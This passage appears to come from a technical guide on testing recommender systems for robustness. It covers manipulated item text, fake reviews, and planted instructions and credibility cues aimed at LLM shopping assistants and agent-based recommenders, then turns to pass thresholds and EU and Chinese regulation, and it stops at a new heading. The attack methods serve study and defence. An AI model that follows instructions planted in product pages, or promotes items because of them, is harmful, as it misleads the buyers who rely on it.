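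In their Google experiments, Xing and colleagues measured brief and lasting effects separately. False searches that exploited short-term personalisation raised 371 of 846 first-page results (44%). For long-term personalisation, they counted a success only if the page kept its higher place after 20 unrelated searches. Only 17% of 4,959 first-page results did, even though the researchers used the best of 25 sets of search terms for each page. Testers can run a similar check on a frozen model by adding the user's genuine later actions after the edit and counting how many it takes for the target to drop out of the list.

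The results also depended on a page's starting position. The short-term attack moved a second-placed page to the top in 1.1% of cases, but it moved a tenth-placed page up by at least one place in 62.8%. An average over all pages would depend mostly on how many started near the bottom.

YouTube's suggestion list held 20 to 40 videos at the time, and only two of them came from the viewer's own history. On such a page, the target hit rate at K = 2 matches what an attacker could gain, whereas K = 10 would include eight positions that a polluted history could not affect.

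## Testing with fake reviews and altered item text

Fake users and manipulated histories both falsify the record of what people did. A seller can also attack a recommender that uses item text by changing a product's title or description. Sellers write this text themselves, so they need no fake accounts, clicks or additional access.

### How text reaches the ranking

Many recommenders turn item descriptions and reviews into numbers and combine these with what they have learned from users' behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that this helps with new items, which have few ratings. A new item's text therefore affects its recommendations more than a bestseller's text does.

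In the shop example, the kettle's embedding was (0.2, 1.0), with the first number standing for outdoor use. If the shop calculates embeddings from product descriptions, the seller could raise that number to 0.6 by rewriting the kettle's description around camping. For the user who viewed the tent, the rucksack and the stove, the kettle's score would then rise from 0.54 to 0.83, overtaking the sleeping bag's 0.77, without a change to anyone's browsing history.

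If a language model reads the items' text while ranking them, that text can contain claims, evidence cited for those claims, or instructions to the model, as well as a description of the product.

A test that changes only clicks uses the same titles and reviews in both runs, so it can't detect the effects of altered text. A recommender could pass every fake-profile and history test and still promote any product whose seller rewrote the page. Testers can skip the text test only for models that identify items by number and use no text.

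### Changing only the text

To isolate the effect of wording, the tester would:

1. Fix everything else: ratings, clicks, candidate items, the text of other items, the order in which the model reads them, and the model's settings.
2. Choose target items that the recommender should not favour, and record why, such as a requirement the product fails to meet.
3. Write an honest new version of each target's text that keeps the product's shortcomings.
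4. Write a manipulated version with the same length and layout.
5. Run the recommender with the original text, the honest rewrite and the manipulated one. If the model learns from text during training, retrain it each time.
6. Report the manipulated result minus the honest one as the effect of the manipulation.

The honest rewrite serves as a control because a tidier page may help a product even if everything on it is true. Comparing the manipulated page only with the original would count that benefit as an effect of manipulation. The difference between the original and the honest rewrite is also worth reporting because it shows how much presentation alone affects the recommendations.

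### SafeGEO's shopping assistants

In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on shopping assistants built on language models. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, which means rewriting web content so that AI systems mention it more often. The researchers wrote 600 shopping requests, 100 for each of six product types, such as baby monitors and office chairs. For each request, ChatGPT's shopping research tool found about 20 candidate products and web pages about them. The researchers then replaced all product and vendor names with invented ones.

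Each request contains hard requirements and softer preferences. GPT-5.5 extracted these and checked every candidate against them, which gave each product a reference score:

utility = α × share of hard requirements met + (1 − α) × weighted preference score − λ × penalties

The penalties cover problems such as missing evidence and safety concerns. The reference ranking puts products that meet every hard requirement first, then sorts by utility. For each request, the researchers drew three targets at random from the products outside the correct answers. Of the 1,800 targets, 1,754 failed at least one hard requirement. In one case, the buyer needs a transcription tool that includes single sign-on in its cheapest paid plan, but the target offers it only in a more expensive plan.

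The attacks combine seven techniques:

| What changes | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Content | Claiming to meet a requirement the product fails; leaving out a shortcoming; adding favourable but barely relevant material |
| Apparent support | Presenting the seller's page as independent; adding ratings or expert-sounding language that does not support the claim |
| Presentation to the model | Making the product prominent through headings and repetition; addressing instructions to the AI |

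Seven of the 22 attack variants use one technique each, three use all the techniques in one row, and four combine rows. The other eight imitate pages a seller might publish, such as a buyer's guide or an FAQ. Every rewritten page has ten lines with fixed roles, and an attack may change only the lines assigned to its techniques. The honest rewrite fills the same ten lines truthfully. The material given to the model averaged 3,911 words with the original page, 3,905 with the honest rewrite and 3,925 under attack, so length can't explain the results.

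The main measure, Target@3, is the share of cases where the target is among the assistant's top three recommendations. The table gives percentages, and the manipulated column is an average over the eight realistic variants.

| Model | Target@3, original page | Target@3, honest rewrite | Target@3, manipulated page | Top three include a correct product, honest → manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 | 79.6 | 71.2 → 67.9 |
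| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.8 | 8.1 | 78.3 | 61.2 → 60.8 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.4 | 12.7 | 90.9 | 50.7 → 47.9 |

A random choice of three from 20 products would include the target 15% of the time. All three models chose the target less often than that with honest pages and far more often with manipulated ones. The largest rise was 83.2 percentage points, when a page used all seven techniques against Devstral. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was the most resistant, but its rate rose from 4.6% to 72.6%.

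The assistants still found a correct product almost as often as before, because the target usually displaced something else in the top three. The last column therefore does not reflect most of the damage, which is much clearer in the first recommendation. With Gemma, that recommendation broke a hard requirement in 16.9% of cases after the honest rewrite and in 75.6% under attack.

That figure also depends on the choice of control. With the original pages, Gemma's first recommendation broke a requirement in 22.7% of cases, more often than with the honest rewrite, probably because the rewrite states the product's shortcoming plainly. Measured against the original page, the attack would appear to add 53 points of harm instead of 59.

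The manipulation did not require false claims. Under the published template, only two techniques may alter the line stating the product's shortcoming, and the "popularity-heavy profile" uses neither. It adds awards and adoption figures and makes the product more prominent, and it put the target into Gemma's top three in 79.3% of cases. A platform that checked seller pages only for false statements would miss this profile.

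Wen and colleagues always include the manipulated page among the 22 documents the assistant reads, so these percentages don't reflect how often a search would find it. If a search returned the page for one request in ten, a gain of 76 points would shrink to about 8 across all requests. The study also covers only text and single requests, while a real assistant might look at images or ask a follow-up question.

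The reference labels are also imperfect. In an audit of 60 cases, two people agreed on 77% of judgements about whether a product met a requirement, and GPT-5.5 agreed with each of them about as often. Target@3 is more reliable here because calculating it doesn't require these judgements, though deciding whether the promotion was harmful still requires them.

### Five mitigations

Wen and colleagues then changed the assistants' instructions in five ways and repeated the attacks. These are the Target@3 percentages.

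| Mitigation | Gemma | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 |
| Defensive prompt: require clear support for important claims | 64.5 | 67.3 | 88.2 |
| Rationale elicitation: give a reason and cite a source for each choice | 64.6 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
| Evidence breakdown: list supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking | 49.9 | 39.1 | 73.2 |
| Context balancing: compare claims across all sources | 68.1 | 73.8 | 87.8 |
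| Instruction filtering: ignore commands found in source text | 77.4 | 81.3 | 90.5 |

Evidence breakdown worked best on every model. With the honest rewrite as the baseline, it removed 56% of the attack's effect on Qwen, 39% on Gemma and 23% on Devstral. Even with evidence breakdown, Qwen recommended the target almost five times as often as it did with honest pages.

Asking for reasons was a poor defence. It helped the attacker against two models, and with Gemma it cut the quality of the top five (NDCG based on the reference utility) from 68.6 to 39.9. Gemma's answers suggest why explanations offer so little protection. The target reached the top three 92.8% of the time when the answer did not note its shortcoming, and still did so 58.6% of the time when the answer did.

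Instruction filtering had a weak effect, but the standard prompt, used in the "None" row, already told the models to ignore instructions inside source documents. The experiment therefore measures the effect of giving that instruction more fully, and an assistant without it might gain more from filtering. The mitigation study also used only attacked cases, so an operator would need to test each mitigation on honest pages too, to find out whether it makes ordinary recommendations worse.

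### Promotion without invented words

Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *C3H*, restricted the attacker further. The seller could edit only the target item's listing and could not query the recommender, a frozen VIP5 model that ranks items using both text and images. Text edits could delete and reorder words but not add any, and image edits were limited to mild changes such as framing.

On the MicroLens data set, the share of users with the target item in their top 20 rose from zero to 27.3%. It reached 17.3% when the product feature to emphasise was chosen at random from a list already filtered for agreement between text and image. Most of the gain therefore came from the general editing method, and the rest from the paper's scoring of features.

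Those averages cover nine targets and 1,000 users. The target was always among the candidates the model ranked, so the 27.3% doesn't measure what share of users would see it if the system first had to select it from a full catalogue.

Banning invented words also doesn't guarantee an honest listing, because the procedure marks negative words for deletion, and dropping them can mislead readers. An honest control would delete the same number of words but keep the criticisms.

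### Separating text from fake behaviour

A fake review usually comes with a rating, so it adds both text and a score to the recommender's data. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* presents RAGAN, an attack that gives each fake user ratings and reviews. One component learns rating patterns from genuine users and uses a language model to write matching reviews, with retrieved genuine reviews as examples. A second component uses a surrogate model that takes reviews as input to estimate how well the fake profiles promote the target. A third tries to distinguish the fake profiles from genuine ones. A weight λ sets the balance between promotion and concealment, so a test report should state its value.

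The paper reports that RAGAN transfers better and is harder to detect than earlier attacks. A lead over a ratings-only attack cannot be credited to the reviews, however, because the two methods also choose different ratings. To separate them, a tester can generate one set of fake users and retrain the recommender on four versions of the data:

| Run | Fake ratings | Text attached to them |
|---|---|---|
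| A | None | None |
| B | Included | None |
| C | Same as B | Ordinary reviews that match the ratings but do not promote |
| D | Same as B | The attack's generated reviews |

Suppose the target hit rates in A, B, C and D are 1.0%, 3.0%, 3.4% and 5.0%. The ratings added 2.0 percentage points, the presence of any text added 0.4, and the persuasive wording added 1.6. A recommender that ignores reviews should give the same result in B, C and D apart from random variation, so testing one is a useful check on the procedure.

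*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* reports part of such a comparison for titles. Its attack, PUDA, first infers the platform's hidden instructions from the recommender's answers and trains a surrogate model. It then rewrites the target's title in the style of popular items, while limiting how much the meaning changes, and adds fake users numbering 2% of the genuine ones. The researchers compared PUDA with simpler title edits, with and without randomly built fake users. The targets were five of the least popular items, and the hit rates are percentages.

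| Title edit | Amazon Beauty, top 10: title alone → with fake users | Goodreads, top 50: title alone → with fake users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0105 (clean) | 0 (clean) |
| Typos (DeepWordBug) | 0.0199 → 0.0318 | 0.0187 → 0.0375 |
| Added punctuation (PuncAttack) | 0.0159 → 0.0159 | 0.0657 → 0.0552 |
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 0.0079 → 0.0080 | 0.0587 → 0.0563 |
| PUDA | 0.0405 (both together) | 0.0657 (both together) |

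PUDA almost quadrupled the clean rate on Beauty, from about 4 of the data set's 40,226 users to 16, using about 800 fake accounts. On Goodreads, a data set of book reading, it only matched the rate achieved by adding punctuation to the title, which required no fake users. That rate is about 4 of 6,031 users, so a difference of one or two people could change the order of the attacks. PUDA's lead on Beauty also reflects both better titles and better fake users, since the rival attacks were given random fake users.

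An incident from October 2026 shows the same mixture of signals outside the laboratory. *Island finds MicrosoftSystem64 campaign in GitHub repos* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security firm Island linked at least 88 GitHub repositories to a campaign that spread remote-access malware. According to *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* (Neely, 2026), the attackers made the repositories look established with working features, invented development histories and automated copying that inflated their apparent popularity. When Island's researchers asked ChatGPT in a new logged-out session for the best options for a particular Shopify integration, one of the campaign's repositories was among the top suggestions. Google's AI Overview also recommended it.

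According to Neely, Island can't tell which signal caused the recommendation, or whether the attackers were trying to influence AI at all. The description, the working code or the faked activity alone could have been enough. A controlled test would show an assistant the same repository several times and change one signal at a time. Intent is clearer in a campaign Techzine describes, in which attackers optimised repositories for AI assistants. In Island's controlled tests, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude suggested several of these repositories.

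### Detecting manipulated text

A platform can also try to detect manipulated text before it reaches the recommender. In *GuardAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2027) built a detector that uses a language model to judge titles and descriptions. The detector revises its written rules after mistakes. They trained and tested it on six kinds of title edit, from typos to complete rewrites.

| Data and detector | Manipulated texts caught (%) | Genuine texts wrongly flagged (%) |
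|---|---|---|
| Amazon, GuardAgent | 88 | 3 |
| Amazon, perplexity detector | 2 | 1 |
| Yelp, GuardAgent | 68 | 1 |
| Yelp, perplexity detector | 1 | 1 |

A perplexity detector, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, missed almost all the manipulated text, so fluent wording is not reliable evidence that a text is genuine. GuardAgent was weakest on single-word changes, which can look like normal variation, particularly in business names.

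GuardAgent's precision on Amazon was 97% in a test where half the texts were manipulated. At the same error rates, its precision would be about 23% if only one listing in a hundred were manipulated.

Yang and colleagues also tested it on DrunkAgent, an attack that was not in its training data, and it detected every case. But the published example contains explicit commands and long runs of exclamation marks, so this result is little evidence that it would detect a subtle new attack.

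The researchers kept only manipulations that had succeeded in promoting their targets, which makes the detection rate more relevant to real damage. But the genuine texts were all originals, with no honest rewrites among them. Including some would show whether the detector flags manipulation or any polished text. As with fake-user detectors, the tester should also restore the original wording of flagged listings and measure how much promotion remains.

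### Recommenders made of agents

Some experimental recommenders represent each user and item as a language-model agent with a written memory. In AgentCF, for example, a user agent compares films, and then the user and film agents update their memories. Planted text can therefore spread from agent to agent, and an attack may succeed long before any recommendation list changes.

*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks and four defences on AgentCF. The experiments used 100 users from MovieLens-100K with 200, 100 or 50 films, and each user agent considered one, two or three films per turn. In the main experiments, the attacker controlled a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the film agents. Some attacks planted an unusual idea, such as an obscure theatrical genre, while others tried to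 extract private information.

For the attacks that spread content, another language model acts as judge. After each turn it compares every honest agent's memory with the original and labels the agent contaminated or clean:

contamination rate = honest agents labelled contaminated / all honest agents

Hu and colleagues calculate this rate separately for users and films. With 75 honest users, one agent changes the user rate by 1.3 percentage points. An agent can hold a planted idea in memory without recommending anything different, so this is not a target hit rate, and a test of promotion still has to examine the recommendation lists.

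Contamination usually grew quickly and then levelled off, but the fastest early growth did not always lead to the highest final level. For example, a hypothetical system that gains 10 points a turn and stops at 40% would be more contaminated after four turns than one that gains 5 points a turn and stops at 60%, but less contaminated after twelve. In one experiment, contamination of film agents grew faster at first with one film per turn than with two, but ended higher with two.

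Hu and colleagues identify eight sources of variation and conclude that one success rate is not enough to describe such a system's robustness.

| Source of variation | What to report |
|---|---|
| Candidate count | Items each user agent considers per turn |
| Catalogue concentration | Number of users relative to items |
| Phase of the attack | Early growth and final level |
| Victim's role | Separate rates for user and item agents |
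| Attacker placement | Share of each kind of agent under attacker control |
| Attack style | Type of wording and where it enters |
| Language model | Which model runs the agents, since some correct planted content better |
| Task and instructions | Subject area and system prompt |

Misspelled or otherwise distorted item text spread much less than a planted idea, because agents corrected the distortions when they summarised their memories but kept the idea. A tester who tried only typos would overestimate the system's resistance to attacks.

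The study does not test the last row of the table, since all its data concern films. Changing the number of films per turn also changed the task, from liking or disliking one film to ranking two or three, so the number of films alone may not explain the differences. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test statistical significance across repeated random seeds, so small gaps between configurations may be due to chance.

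They also did not fully calibrate the judge against human labels, although they spot-checked it by searching memories for the planted content. Judge errors can distort the shape of a curve as well as its height. A judge that misses 10% of contaminated agents and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would produce a measured rate of 5% when the true rate is zero, 13.5% when it is 10%, and 39% when it is 40%. Running the judge on a system with no attacker measures how often it flags clean agents, and a sample of memories labelled by people can show how often it misses contaminated ones.

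## Setting an adversarial accuracy threshold

A tester who has measured an attack's effect still has to decide how large an effect is acceptable. Image classification, in which a program assigns each picture to a category such as "cat" or "dog", has a standard measure for this. Adversarial accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a fixed limit, such as changing no pixel's brightness by more than 3%:

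adversarial accuracy = pictures labelled correctly under every permitted change / all pictures

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and an attacker finds changes that make it mislabel 350 of those. Its adversarial accuracy is 600/1,000, or 60%, so it fails a test with a 70% threshold. Attackers rarely try every permitted change, so the measured figure is an upper limit, and a better attack could lower it.

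### Why the measure does not carry over directly

A top-10 list has no single right answer, unlike a picture of a cat, which has one right label. The hidden item in an accuracy test is one of many that the user might have liked, so a list that misses it may still be good. Testers can therefore measure how accuracy changes on average, but they can't count how many lists stay correct.

Accuracy directly measures the success of an attack on a classifier, because the attacker wants the classifier to make mistakes. A push attack on a recommender aims to get people to see the target item, however, and may succeed while barely reducing accuracy.

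An attacker can alter each picture shown to an image classifier separately, but a set of fake profiles enters a recommender's training data once and affects all users together. Suppose one set of fake profiles puts a product into half of all users' recommendation lists, and a different set puts it into the other half's. An attacker who can add only one set can reach at most 50% of users, but a tester who took the worst result for each user, as in image tests, would report 100%. A fake-profile test should instead average the results over users for each attack, then take the worst average. In a test of manipulated histories on a frozen model, the tester can search for the worst edit to each user's history separately, as with pictures.

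A new entry in a browsing history should often change the recommendations, whereas a small change to a picture of a cat should not change an image classifier's label. A pass rule that measures only changes in the recommendations would therefore give a perfect score to a shop that shows everyone the same hand-picked list, which is immune to fake behaviour but useless as a recommender.

Zhang and colleagues offer a definition closer to what a recommender test needs. They call a recommender robust if its performance stays within a tolerance t for every change Δ to the training data within a budget b:

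|M(D) − M(D + Δ)| ≤ t for every Δ of size at most b

M is the performance on the test data after training on the data in brackets. Because of the vertical bars, an improvement counts against the recommender, as it does in the survey's formula for relative change, but a pass rule should limit only losses. With the bars and a tolerance of 0.18 percentage points of NDCG@20, undefended SASRec would pass despite losing 0.16 points in the survey's experiment, while SASRec with the LoRec defence would fail for gaining 0.20.

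### Pass rules in symbols

Let A₀ be accuracy in the clean run and A(a) be accuracy under attack a. H₀ and H(a) are the corresponding target hit rates, and O(a) is the overlap between the recommendation lists from the clean and attacked runs. The Greek letters are limits that the tester chooses.

| Rule | The recommender passes if | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy floor | A(a) ≥ α | A large loss from a high starting point |
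| Retention floor | A(a) / A₀ ≥ ρ | Poor accuracy even without an attack |
| Exposure ceiling | H(a) − H₀ ≤ τ | Damage to items other than the target |
| Overlap floor | O(a) ≥ ω | A promotion that changes one place in each list |
| Combined rule | It meets all the chosen conditions | Anything that none of the conditions measures |

For a nuke attack, the exposure condition becomes H₀ − H(a) ≤ τ. The adversarial accuracy threshold is α under an accuracy floor and ρ × A₀ under a retention floor.

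A minimum share of accuracy retained under attack and a minimum accuracy under attack can favor different recommenders. Suppose an attack lowers one recommender's recall from 0.100 to 0.098 and another's from 0.200 to 0.188. The first keeps 98% of its recall and the second keeps 94%, so only the first meets a 95% retention threshold, even though the second still finds almost twice as many of the items people want. If the threshold is instead a recall of 0.150 under attack, only the second meets it.

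A combined rule for the kettle marketplace could require recall of at least 0.180, retention of at least 95% and no more than 0.5 percentage points of added target exposure. The recall floor excludes the hand-picked list, the retention floor limits general damage, and the exposure ceiling limits promotion of the target. An overlap floor is worth adding only if the operator cares about side effects.

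None of these rules means anything until the test plan specifies:

- the attacks, including their software versions and how long each may search;
- the attack budget;
- the list length K;
- the target items, or the procedure for drawing them, and the users eligible to count;
- whether the worst result or the average decides the verdict, separately for attacks, targets and retrainings.

An overlap floor also needs a named similarity measure.

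### Three attacks on one recommender

In an invented test with 10,000 eligible users and one hidden item per user, the clean recall is 0.200 and the clean target hit rate is 0.001. The tester runs three attacks within the same budget.

| Attack | Recall | Accuracy retention | Target hit rate | Added exposure (percentage points) | Extra users who see the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | n/a | 0.001 | n/a | n/a |
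| A | 0.198 | 99% | 0.003 | 0.2 | 20 |
| B | 0.196 | 98% | 0.008 | 0.7 | 70 |
| C | 0.194 | 97% | 0.040 | 3.9 | 390 |

The recommender passes against all three attacks under a 95% retention floor, but only against A under an exposure ceiling of 0.5 points. Under attack C, the hidden item appears in only 60 fewer users' lists, but the target appears in 390 more. A retention floor of 98.5% would give the same verdicts as the exposure ceiling, but only because recall and exposure move together in this example. They would not if the target took only the last place in each list, as in the earlier kettle example.

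The result can also depend on whether the threshold applies to the worst case or the average. If the plan includes only A and B, their average added exposure is 0.45 points, which passes, but the worst is 0.7, which fails. With all three attacks, the average is 1.6 points, and the recommender fails either way. But adding seven attacks that have no effect would lower the average to 0.48 points, and the recommender would then pass on the average. It is better to judge attacks by the worst case, because adding attacks can never improve that result and a real attacker can pick the most effective one.

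Averaging results across target items makes sense if the operator wants to know the typical risk to the catalogue, but not if promoting a single item, such as a dangerous medicine, could do serious harm. Averaging across retraining runs is usually appropriate because an attacker can't choose the platform's random seed.

### Where the number comes from

A limit of 0.5 points or 95% needs a justification, which testers can base on the variation between clean runs, the harm that exposure causes, or the attacker's finances.

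Variation between clean runs limits how small an effect the test can detect. In the SASRec results from Zhang and colleagues, NDCG@20 fell by 0.16 points under attack from a clean average of 6.50%. That loss is smaller than the spread of either the clean score (0.33 points) or the attacked score (0.50 points). A 95% retention floor would be 6.18%, about one spread below the clean average. If the spreads are standard deviations and the results are normally distributed, about one clean run in six would fail the test. For matrix factorisation, with a clean score of 0.69% and a spread of 0.01 points, the same floor is more than three spreads below the clean score, so false alarms would be rare.

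Averaging several runs reduces the noise in the comparison. With n clean and n attacked runs, the standard error of the difference between the SASRec averages is √((0.33² + 0.50²) / n). With three runs of each kind, a loss of 5% of the clean score, or 0.325 points, could easily be chance. About fourteen of each would bring twice the standard error below that loss.

Noise in the measurements does not determine how much manipulation users should have to tolerate. Even if a recommender's target exposure varies by two percentage points between clean runs, a two-point shift caused by manipulation can still be unacceptable. If the acceptable harm is smaller than the noise, the tester needs to do more runs rather than loosen the limit.

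To base the limit on harm, the operator first decides how much harm to accept and works backwards. Suppose the kettle overheats, and the operator of the 50,000-user marketplace decides that one attack should lead no more than five extra people to buy it. If 2% of those who see it buy it, up to 250 extra people may see it, so the limit is 250/50,000, or 0.5 percentage points. On a platform with ten million users, the same five buyers would give a limit of 0.0025 points, which is too small to measure with a sample of 10,000 users because each user is 0.01 points. A fixed percentage permits more harm as a platform grows, so a test report should also state the limit as a number of people.

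The attacker's finances give a different limit, the exposure at which an attack starts to pay. Let s be the number of fake users as a share of genuine ones, c the cost of each fake user, q the share of people who buy after seeing the target, and m the profit per sale. The attack breaks even when

added exposure = (s × c) / (q × m)

Suppose a seller promotes a kettle by adding 1% fake users at £4 each, the lowest price per review that Which? found, and the kettle has a 2% purchase rate and a £5 profit per sale. The break-even point is 0.04/0.10, or 40 points, so the seller loses money unless the attack reaches 40% of all users. For an espresso machine with a £100 profit, the break-even point is 2 points. If people see the list every week for ten weeks and are equally likely to buy each time, these figures fall to about 4 points and 0.2 points.

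This method can justify a very lax limit. A 40-point ceiling on the marketplace would let 20,000 people see an unsafe kettle because selling it earns too little to pay for the attack. The method also fails for attackers who aren't seeking profit, such as political campaigns. Testers should normally base the verdict on the harm-based limit and use the cost calculation to check whether the attack budget is realistic.

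### Uncertainty over users, targets and retrainings

Attack B exceeded the 0.5-point ceiling by only 0.2 points, so the tester needs to know how precise the result is. If 70 of the 10,000 users started seeing the target item in their recommendations and none stopped seeing it, the 95% confidence interval for added exposure is 0.54 to 0.86 points, which is above the ceiling. With 1,000 users and the same percentages, the interval would be about 0.2 to 1.2 points, and the tester couldn't tell whether the attack exceeded the ceiling.

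That interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of users. All 10,000 lists come from the same pair of trained models, and another pair might give a different result. Suppose the 0.7 is the average of five pairs of clean and attacked runs that gave 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4 points. The 95% interval over retrainings runs from 0.1 to 1.3, so five pairs are too few to tell whether attack B breaks the rule. Finding out would require more retrainings, because testing more users on the same models doesn't measure how much results vary between retrainings.

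The tester also needs to account for variation between targets, because a result for one target describes only that item, however many users the test includes. With 20 targets, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing 20 targets at random from the 20, allowing repeats, averaging their results, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those averages is the interval. Each time the tester draws a target, they must include the results for all its users, because treating each user-target pair as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

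The plan can then define three outcomes. For an exposure ceiling, the recommender passes if the whole interval lies at or below the limit and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the limit falls inside the interval, the test is undecided and needs more runs. An operator who must decide before those runs are done should treat an undecided result as a fail, because otherwise a small, imprecise test would be the easiest to pass.

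Applying many conditions makes false failures more likely. Suppose a test applies four conditions to each of three attacks, and a recommender that should pass has a 5% chance of failing each of the 12 checks by accident. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The attack with the worst of many noisy results also tends to look more harmful than it is. The tester can handle both problems by repeating the worst attack with new random seeds and using only the new results for the verdict.

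### Choosing the limit before seeing the results

Anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the results of the three attacks can reach almost any verdict. The recommender passes against attack B with a ceiling of 1 point, and against all three attacks with a ceiling of 4 points. It also passes against all three under the 95% retention floor, even though that floor sounds strict. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a model can look more robust under some accuracy measures than others. They compare this to "fairness hacking", in which developers pick the measure that makes a model look fair.

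The simplest protection is a dated test plan, written before the first attacked run, that gives every limit and the reason for it. Clean runs can come earlier, since the tester needs them to estimate noise. Developers should tune a defence on one set of attacks and targets, and the final test should use others. If a limit later turns out to be wrong, the report should give the verdict under both the old and new limits.

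ForHumanity, which writes audit criteria for AI systems, included a similar safeguard in its December 2021 criteria. A testing committee reviews any material change to measures or thresholds, then sends the details to an ethics committee. The criteria also require the testing committee to compare thresholds with industry norms and to record a lack of norms as a high risk. An auditor who followed the criteria would have to record that risk for most recommenders, even those that had passed their tests.

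### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, comes close to requiring such a test for some recommenders. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and keep it throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Data poisoning would include fake profiles, and such inputs would include a manipulated browsing history fed to a trained model.

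Article 15 contains no numerical threshold, and EU AI Regulation Decoded, a compliance newsletter, says that anyone who cites a percentage as satisfying it is inventing the figure. The newsletter points to Article 9(8), which requires testing against metrics and thresholds that are defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. It recommends starting with the intended purpose, then identifying the foreseeable harm, the error that causes it, a measure of that error and finally the threshold. This supports basing the exposure ceiling on harm. A provider who chose the threshold after seeing the results would violate Article 9(8).

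Nolte and colleagues show that the Act uses "robustness" differently from machine-learning researchers. In Article 15, robustness means resilience to errors and faults, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. A compliance file should therefore list a test with random misclicks under robustness and a fake-profile test under cybersecurity. The wording is also stricter for errors, to which systems must be "as resilient as possible", than for attacks, to which they must only be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't require complex models to withstand every attack, but that the remaining risk must be acceptable.

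They also argue that providers must assess each component of a system separately before judging the whole. For a recommender, that could mean separate results for the fake-account detector, the model that selects candidates and the model that ranks them. The Act also requires systems to perform "consistently" but doesn't define how much variation it allows. A platform that retrains every night would need to decide how often to repeat the test.

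Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and most recommenders are not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III as exhaustive. That list has no entry for recommending ordinary products, films or music, so the kettle marketplace falls outside it. The draft does cover several other recommenders:

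| What the system does | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Targets job advertisements at particular social-media users | High-risk |
| Ranks candidates for recruiters | High-risk |
| Ranks self-employed service providers for consumers | High-risk |
| Matches jobseekers with vacancies for an employment agency | High-risk |
| Targets political advertising | High-risk |
| Recommends parties or candidates to voters | High-risk |
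| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who runs the tool | Not high-risk |

A marketplace for plumbers could therefore have to meet Article 15 while a marketplace for kettles does not, even if both use the same software and face the same trade in fake reviews. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The examples may change in the final version.

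The obligations are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a state employment agency's job recommender, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

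### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places a separate duty on very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and include the largest shops, video sites and social networks. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and public health. They must consider how their recommender systems affect those risks, and whether deliberate manipulation of the service, including fake use and automated exploitation, also affects them. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, and Article 37 requires independent audits.

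A fake-profile test would be useful evidence in a risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, but the Act doesn't prescribe one or set a maximum target hit rate. Because the Act focuses on systemic risk, a dangerous product, a false health claim or a political video is a more relevant test target than a harmless product such as a kettle.

Some recommenders could come under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, such as one that targets job advertisements on a very large social network. According to a recital in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the assessment of AI embedded in very large platforms should start with the risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. One well-documented test could therefore be used under both laws if its plan covers systemic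 harms as well as the requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act.

### Technical standards and Chinese rules

Technical standards are supposed to turn the AI Act's general wording into test methods. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish them by 30 April 2025. EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that, as of July 2026, the Official Journal still cited no standard for Article 15.

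Providers may also be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that act's essential requirements is deemed to meet those in Article 15 to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. This could satisfy the law without giving an operator a figure for how much promotion is acceptable.

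ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. It covers neural networks in general, so a tester would still have to adapt its methods to recommender systems by setting limits on the number of fake users or edited histories.

China regulates recommenders more directly. Its 2022 provisions on algorithmic recommendation require providers to review and evaluate their models, data and results regularly. They forbid providers from using algorithms to register fake accounts, generate fake likes or manipulate rankings. The provisions set no numerical limit on how far outsiders may shift a recommendation. Operators in China can also find evaluation criteria in GB/T 42888-2023, the national specification for assessing the security of machine-learning algorithms.

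Neither EU law sets a pass mark for recommenders. Sector rules, contracts and national standards may impose one, so an operator should check those that apply to its service before choosing its own pass mark.

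## Guarantees that hold against every attack within a budget

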